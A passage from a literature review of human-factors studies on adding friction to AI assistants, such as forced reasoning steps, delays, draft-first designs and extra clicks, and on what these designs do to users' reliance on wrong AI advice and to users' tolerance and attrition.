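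The forced steps seem to have lowered performance by about five points when the advice was right, though a drop that small could be chance. If any departure from the AI's suggestion counts as a rejection, d′ (sensitivity) is about 0.2 for plain explanations and 0.5 for forced steps, while the criterion falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. With forced steps, people were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but also more reluctant to take any advice.

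By the break-even formula used for fonts, the forced steps would lead to more correct choices than plain explanations only if more than about one suggestion in five were wrong. If one in 20 were wrong, the same rates would give 65% correct choices after a forced step and 69% with plain explanations.

The three forced designs did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each one, and each person saw three wrong suggestions. The confidence percentage made no significant difference either.

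### Who liked the forced steps and who gained

People rated the forced designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forced designs a little less and were a little less keen to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance.

The paper's claim that people liked the most effective designs least is based mainly on a correlation. The more people trusted a system and wanted to use it, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. This correlation may reflect differences between people as much as between designs, because a trusting person would give high ratings and follow bad advice with any interface.

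Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, and split them at the midpoint. They concluded that forced steps mainly helped the half who enjoyed it more. After wrong advice, accuracy on the full answer rose from 2% to 11% in that half and from 3% to 6% in the other, where the gain could be due to chance. But accuracy on the ingredient to remove rose about equally in both halves, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

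The half of participants who enjoyed thinking trusted the forced designs less than plain explanations and were less keen to use them, while the other half rated both about equally. If this holds, forced steps would annoy the people most willing to make the effort to think.

All of this evidence comes from tasks where people chose between listed options, with advice taken from a prepared table. They didn't have to find a false detail in a fluent paragraph.

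### Writing a reply before reading the AI's

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, applied the idea to generated text. At IBM, 34 people edited an AI's replies to questions about matters such as parental leave and travel rules. They had a company document to check each reply against and a warning in the instructions that the AI might be wrong. Four of the eight replies were wrong, with details that fit the question but not the document.

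One group had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's. Another had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task, the closest of these designs to a required source check. A third saw colours showing how closely the AI's reply matched passages in the document. For comparison, everyone did half of the tasks without the extra step.

The steps improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the harm done by the AI's errors. With only about 11 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But it did show a weakness in the method itself, because people who had written a correct reply themselves often added the AI's wrong one to it, even when the two contradicted each other.

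In the meal task, people could remove only one ingredient, so they had to choose between differing answers. People who write a reply first can compare it with the AI's version, but they don't have to choose between the two, because a text can include both. A form with a field for a single figure, such as the number of weeks of leave, might work better than an empty text box.

Other research suggests that the order matters in longer work too. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes a study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model influenced which information and positions people went on to consider. People who started alone could think more critically if they had enough time. The study did not measure whether people caught false statements.

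### Finishing the argument or questioning the plan

An interface can also leave part of the reasoning to the user. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, users had to reach the missing conclusion themselves, with mixed results.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked people to question the AI's approach before judging its text. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of writing, such as a persuasive essay and a summary of a news article. For each, the AI showed a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing essential step, and the error carried over into the draft.

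After a first look, a control group only pressed a "Proceed" button. A second group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth answered both kinds of question. Everyone then judged the draft again and wrote feedback, and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

People who considered the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a step failing missed the most. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in their doubts about sound drafts or in the effort they reported. Users nevertheless considered the question about a step failing more helpful than the one about assumptions.

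Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions in their summary, but one of their analyses seems to contradict this. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, they report that people who got this question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. That analysis also ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows the faulty drafts as easier to judge than the sound ones, though they were harder in the raw results.

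The most likely explanation is that the statistical model counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. If so, the adjusted analysis supports the recommendation after all and suggests a real gain over the control group; otherwise, the question did harm. Until the researchers settle this, the safest reading is that no forced question clearly beat a plain button.

### One more click

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested a lighter version of advice on request. Their 100 participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see a language model's answer. For 53 of them, a second button appeared in any subject where they had scored higher than the model on a short quiz, with text asking whether they really wanted to see the answer and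 giving their own expected score next to the model's.

People who faced this extra step looked at the model's answers less often. Their accuracy barely changed, so Collins and colleagues see the greater independence as a success. It is less clear whether the step helped people catch errors, because the researchers didn't report separate results for questions where the model was wrong, and people who never see an answer can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

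People also looked less often at the model's answers in biology, where the second button never appeared because nobody had beaten the model on the quiz. They may have concluded from the other subjects that the model was weak in general, as their estimates of its accuracy fell in all four subjects. The extra step was meant to discourage needless reliance, but it also discouraged people from using the model where it was most likely to help.

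### Explaining code and opening sources

Programming courses also use forced steps. Chen and Gero cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners had to explain or trace AI-generated code, or predict what it would do, before they could use it. According to Ghosh and colleagues, having learners explain their reasoning before they received the code kept them engaged and prevented passive copying.

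These studies measured learning rather than how well people catch errors, though someone who traces a program line by line may well find a bug. Retyping the code would probably help less with finding bugs, because a person can copy a faulty line without thinking about what it does.

For factual answers, the equivalent forced step is to make people open a source, but the available evidence is mostly about people who were free to ignore the links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary chatbot. People accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones when the answers had clickable sources than when they had none. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources are among the few additions in this literature that improved people's responses to both right and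 wrong answers.

But opening a source does not guarantee an independent judgement. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied on the chatbot too much. People who trusted the chatbot tended to ask it to confirm its own answer. Even people who distrusted it looked for agreement with its answer, because they had seen that answer first. Requiring people to open a source would increase a share that was already high here, without changing what they look for in it. Having them write down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's might help, if they know enough to give one.

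### Answers that arrive slowly

Waiting is the simplest forced step because the user doesn't have to do anything. Park and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were better at judging an algorithm's advice when it took longer to arrive. Buçinca and colleagues used this idea in their 30-second wait, expecting people to form their own answer during it and then compare that answer with the AI's.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 Americans three writing or advice tasks to do with a GPT-4o chatbot, such as inventing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend. The chatbot began every answer after a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

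| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a delay, writing tasks | 29% | 61% | 80% |
| Noticed a delay, advice tasks | 24% | 73% | 83% |
| Thoughtfulness of the answers (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The delay did not affect how many questions people asked or how much they trusted the answers. But they rated the answers as more thoughtful after the longer waits, although the same model wrote them all. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that, among identical AI-made images, people sometimes preferred those that took longer to appear.

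Users seem to have taken the wait as a sign of quality, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to use delay as a safeguard. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they used the time themselves, for instance to plan their next question. A few others became more careful, and some double-checked the output, mostly at the longer delays.

Tan and colleagues did not plant errors, so their study can't show whether waiting helped people catch more of them. The evidence that delay alone improves people's judgement of wrong answers comes from decision aids, and even there it is weak. In the meal experiment, three designs, including the wait, did better as a group than plain explanations, but the published results don't show that the wait did better by itself. For generated text, the ratings give no sign that waiting makes people more critical.

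People also dislike long waits in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest virtual character they had talked to and rejected the slowest. Chen and Gero considered long waits before each reply but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion for a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

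### Time or judgement

Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable difference between the results of the 30-second wait and those of the more demanding steps. This is the best evidence that forced steps work simply by taking time, but participants could use the wait to work out an answer from the photograph in front of them. Someone waiting for a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar subject has nothing to work on, so a delay of the same length may not help.

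The other evidence suggests that judgement is what helps. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who had to supply the missing conclusion spent nearly twice as long on the advice about the jars but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The two questions about the AI's plan both required thought, but people missed more errors with one than with the other. In the story experiments, the benefit of correcting the text did not come from the extra time, and a slower pace made readers repeat more errors.

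These comparisons cover different tasks, and some rely on small groups, but they suggest that a forced step helps when it makes people compare a particular claim with something else they know or can see. For example, asking *What did the AI assume here?* makes people check whether a step in the AI's answer is sound, whereas asking *What if this step failed?* encourages them to take the step as given and think about its importance.

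One explanation, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), is that people accept bad advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. On this view, deciding first makes checking easier, because someone who has already chosen an ingredient has done most of the thinking and can notice with almost no extra effort that the AI disagrees. A wait delays the advice but doesn't make it easier to check.

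None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would give people the same flawed text with either a blank wait, an unrelated task of equal length, or a question about the doubtful claim. It would also include error-free text, to show whether the question only made people more suspicious.

If judging the particular claim is what matters, a long AI answer would need many forced steps, which few people would tolerate. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is. Users would find this easier to tolerate, but it has the same weakness as uncertainty highlighting, because no step would appear where the model is confidently wrong.

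## What friction costs users: six chatbot designs compared

Most experiments on forced steps try one or two of them on tasks that have a right answer. Chen and Gero built six into chatbots that people used for writing, and measured what each cost in effort and time. Their 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no chatbot and one with each of these designs:

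- People had to write a prompt of at least 20 words, and the reply was only about half as long as the prompt.
- People had to draft a reply of their own before the chatbot gave one that built on it.
- People had to hold down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0, which takes both hands, to see the answer.
- People could see the answer for only 15 seconds at a time and couldn't copy it.
- The chatbot answered with one sentence per turn.
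- The chatbot answered only with questions.

### Workload, time, ownership and memory

After each paragraph, people rated the workload and how strongly they felt the text was their own. After an interview and 50 simple sums, they wrote down as much of each paragraph as they could remember, and two researchers scored their recall from 0 to 1.

| | Added workload | Added minutes | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
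|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | baseline | baseline | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Own draft first | 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Four keys | 4.6 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| One sentence per turn | 4.6 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| Questions only | 5.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| 15-second windows | 5.7 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Long prompts | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| No chatbot | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 0.88 |

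The ownership and recall figures are the ordinary chatbot's averages plus the published differences. Workload is the mean of five ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration. It has no natural unit, so it is best judged against the last row.

People took 3.2 minutes to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, 4.5 minutes with none and between 5.2 and 6.6 minutes with the altered ones. They were slower with every altered chatbot than when they wrote alone, and they found the work harder with five of the six. They also felt less ownership of the result and remembered less of it. On these figures, someone who wants to feel like the author of a short opinion piece would do better to write it without a chatbot. The results might differ for longer texts or for subjects that need research, and Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs, so the chatbots may have improved them.

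Recall was best when people wrote most of the text themselves. The design that made people draft a reply first improved recall least, and its gain over the ordinary chatbot was not significant. People stated their own view at the start, but the chatbot still gave them finished prose to use afterwards. At IBM, too, people who had written a correct reply often added the AI's wrong one as well.

In a second memory test, people had to pick the sentence they had written from four similar ones. Of the 24 people, 15 succeeded after using the ordinary chatbot, 23 after the questions and all 24 after the one-sentence answers (calculated from the published averages). The gains from the other designs were not significant.

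None of these measures shows whether people catch errors. Chen and Gero planted no errors and chose topics that need no outside facts. Remembering a text better doesn't by itself protect people from its errors, since Marsh's story readers gave more false answers when they had more exposure to the false details. Some of the designs might make checking harder, because users can't open a source while holding down four keys. A chatbot that only asks questions makes fewer claims that could be wrong, but a question can also contain a false detail, as the question about Moses does.

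### Capitals, shaking text and other discarded ideas

Chen and Gero also tried something close to a hard-to-read font. They put random letters in capitals, made the answers shake and replaced some nouns with symbols that readers had to decode. They dropped all three designs before the study because they judged the answers too hard to read and use, so there are no figures on how readers would have done. The Brush Script font that Song and Schwarz used was much less of an obstacle.

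The researchers kept designs that seemed to direct people's effort towards the writing or the answer, and rejected those that were merely unpleasant. In the interviews, participants complained that some of the remaining designs were merely unpleasant too.

### What people liked, and when

The evidence on how much people liked each design comes from frustration ratings and interviews, because the study did not ask people to rank the designs or say which they would use again. Frustration rose most with the long prompts and the 15-second windows, by about 7.5 points each, and least with the design where people wrote a draft first, by 2.3 points. One person called having to write 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off". Another thought the timed windows served only to frustrate people.

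People disagreed most about the chatbot that answered with questions. One participant found that its questions gave useful directions for thinking. Another already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so the questions got in the way. When Chen and Gero asked people to imagine their own writing assistant, many described one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly. Some wanted to turn the obstacles on and off, and one would keep the questions for studying but make them optional for writing.

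The ratings and the interviews didn't always match. The draft-first design raised ownership ratings by only one point, yet people named it second most often when asked which design had given them the greatest sense of ownership. The design could therefore look weak or strong on ownership, depending on which question was used to judge it.

### Getting round the obstacles

Chen and Gero expected people to pad their prompts to reach 20 words, so their software rejected prompts that repeated the same sentence more than three times. One participant still got longer answers without thinking any harder by adding long strings of single letters to ordinary requests, and another did so by pasting the chatbot's earlier answers into new prompts. Chen and Gero also blocked copying in the 15-second design, because people could otherwise have moved the answer somewhere it stayed visible.

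Other user reactions are harder to classify. People sent an average of 6.0 prompts when the chatbot gave one-sentence answers, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary chatbot. One person asked for a thesis, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. This could be careful planning or a way to get the usual complete answer piece by piece. When answers were blurred or timed, people asked for shorter ones they could read at a glance, and one person gave up on the answer and wrote the paragraph alone.

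### An extra click for people who beat the model

All six designs put the obstacle on every answer, whether or not the user needed it. By contrast, Collins and colleagues showed their second button only in subjects where the user had beaten the language model's average on a short quiz, and the button led people to look at the model's answers less often.

The quiz had five questions per subject, and its result decided whether the button appeared for all ten later questions in that subject. The paper's formula reverses the comparison, but the description and results fit this rule. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers deliberately lowered its accuracy in foreign policy and computer science.

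| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| People who got the extra click, out of 53 | 42 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy as guessed by people without the extra click | 53% | 63% | 58% | 60% |
| Model's accuracy as guessed by the 53 | 45% | 57% | 53% | 55% |
| Right answers by people without the extra click | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
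| Right answers by the 53 | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |

Five questions are too few to show whether a user knows more than the model. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 37% chance of getting at least two of five right. In mathematics or foreign policy, a guesser who got two right would have been told that they answered about four in ten questions correctly and the model only three in ten, although the model was slightly better than they were. The rule also applies to whole subjects rather than single questions, so it gave no protection against the one in ten biology answers that were wrong.

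People in the ordinary group thought the model was about equally good at everything, so they overrated it by 33 points in mathematics and underrated it by 30 points in biology. The other group's estimates were five to eight points lower, which made them more accurate in foreign policy and mathematics and less accurate in computer science and biology. These differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the averages, so they are weak evidence that a lower opinion of the model explains why that group also used it less in biology. That group also rated their own ability 8 to 12 points higher, which could equally explain why they used the model less.

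In biology, copying every answer from the model would have given a score of about 90%, while both groups scored 67%. The extra click did no visible harm there, but a reminder encouraging people to use the model would have helped more.

Some participants wrote that they looked at the model's answer only out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they had already chosen. An extra click can discourage these people from looking without changing how they judge what they see. The researchers also warn that if knowledge of a subject is unevenly spread across social groups, some groups would face the extra step more often than others. A general chatbot would have a more basic problem, since few people would take a test in each subject before asking a question.

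### Obstacles that people install themselves

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to stay until it ends, ordinary users can close the window. The best field evidence on whether people tolerate obstacles comes from tools they install to spend less time on social media.

The phone app one sec interrupts people whenever they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict. They wait, usually for six seconds, and then decide whether to go on. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.3 million such interruptions from 1,039 users, who had used the app for 13 weeks on average. People turned back 33% of the time. Over time, they tried to open the restricted apps less often, but they also turned back from a smaller share of attempts.

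Some users said they now opened Instagram only when they had a reason to. Another had got used to the wait, which no longer stopped them as it had at first. The delay may also matter less than the explicit option to turn back. Haliburton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, led by Grüning, in which that option reduced use more than anything else in the app.

Twenty-seven percent of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records. The researchers treat these gaps as breaks from the tool, but a gap could also mean that someone didn't try to open Instagram. They also recruited people through a banner inside the app, so the sample excludes those who had already deleted it. The study therefore shows how an obstacle affects people who keep it, but not how many people keep it.

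The browser extension HabitLab adds obstacles to websites that users want to visit less, such as a ten-second wait before Facebook opens. In *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) compared new users who always got the same obstacle with others whose obstacle changed from visit to visit. Varying the obstacle cut daily time on these sites by 34% but nearly doubled the rate at which people stopped using the extension. In a later test, notices explaining that the obstacles would vary cut this rate by more than half, and 80% of new users were still active after a week.

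This complicates Bo and colleagues' suggestion that designers could vary a chatbot's disclaimer so that people don't tune it out. Varying the display may also drive people away, at least if nobody tells them why it keeps changing.

*Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) followed more than 8,000 users of the HabitLab extension as they chose between easy, medium and hard obstacles. Harder obstacles worked better, with a typical visit to Facebook lasting 199 seconds with no obstacle, 185 with an easy one and 135 with a hard one. But people chose easier obstacles over time, and more than half ended up with the extension installed and no obstacles at all. Many switched them off for the current visit and asked HabitLab to offer them again next time. Asking people about their preferences occasionally helped to keep them as users, but asking too often led more of them to leave.

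In *Conservation of Procrastination*, Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues (2019) report that more frequent obstacles on one site did not lead people to spend more time on other sites or on their phones. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a field study in which the app one sec reduced Instagram use without much frustration.

This goodwill probably wouldn't carry over to chatbots. People install one sec because they want to use Instagram less, so they count a skipped visit as a success. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the answer, and can get it from a rival chatbot in a few seconds. The figures from these tools are probably closer to the best a designer of AI checks could hope for.

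### How long ChatGPT's users will wait

Most of the evidence from AI products is about waiting for answers rather than checking them. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings because, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), "users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to the standard setting in February, after testing.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan to slower models, which could take minutes to answer. Subscribers on higher plans kept the feature. It had raised the share of free users who used the slower models from under 1% to 7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report in which an unnamed source said the feature had reduced the number of daily users. The report doesn't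 give the size of the drop, and it may not have been the main reason for the change, since the slower models were also expensive to run.

If the source is right, people used ChatGPT less because of waits that gave them better answers. They would probably not be more patient with a pause meant only to make them reread. In the laboratory, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful, so ratings are a poor guide to what people do when they can leave. But the waits in ChatGPT were much longer than those in the laboratory, and a short pause might drive away few users.

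### Who leaves

Users may dislike a design, lose time to it, work around it or stop using it. These are four different outcomes, and none of the studies here measured all of them for a step that makes people check an AI answer.

| | Liking | Time | Workarounds | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Gero | Frustration ratings and interviews | Measured | Found in the logs | Not possible |
| Collins and colleagues | A few comments | Measured | Not reported | People could skip the model's answers but not change tools |
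| Haliburton and colleagues, one sec | Survey comments | Openings counted, not minutes | Possible breaks from the tool | Not measured, since only current users took part |
| Kovacs and colleagues, HabitLab | User feedback | Measured on the restricted sites | Easier settings, or none | Measured |
| The Decoder, on ChatGPT | Company's summary of feedback | Waits of up to minutes | "Answer now" button | Fewer daily users, from one unnamed source |

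The highlighting and cognitive forcing experiments belong with the first two rows. They collected ratings, and most recorded time, but participants had no other tool to switch to.

It also matters which users leave. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas with and without added obstacles, those who relied on the AI most were the least willing to accept obstacles. One of them, who had copied the AI's output word for word, rejected the obstacles outright. Buçinca and colleagues found, by contrast, that the people who enjoyed thinking hard liked the forced steps least. Both studies relied on what people said about the designs, and neither recorded whether anyone left.

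How much a compulsory check helps depends on which users leave because of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a chatbot's users are trusting and catch 20% of its errors, while the other half are careful and catch 60%. The check raises these rates to 50% and 70%, so the average rises from 40% to 60%. If the trusting half then switch to a chatbot without the check, their rate returns to 20%, and the average across all the original users falls to 45%. If the careful half switch instead, the average is 55%.
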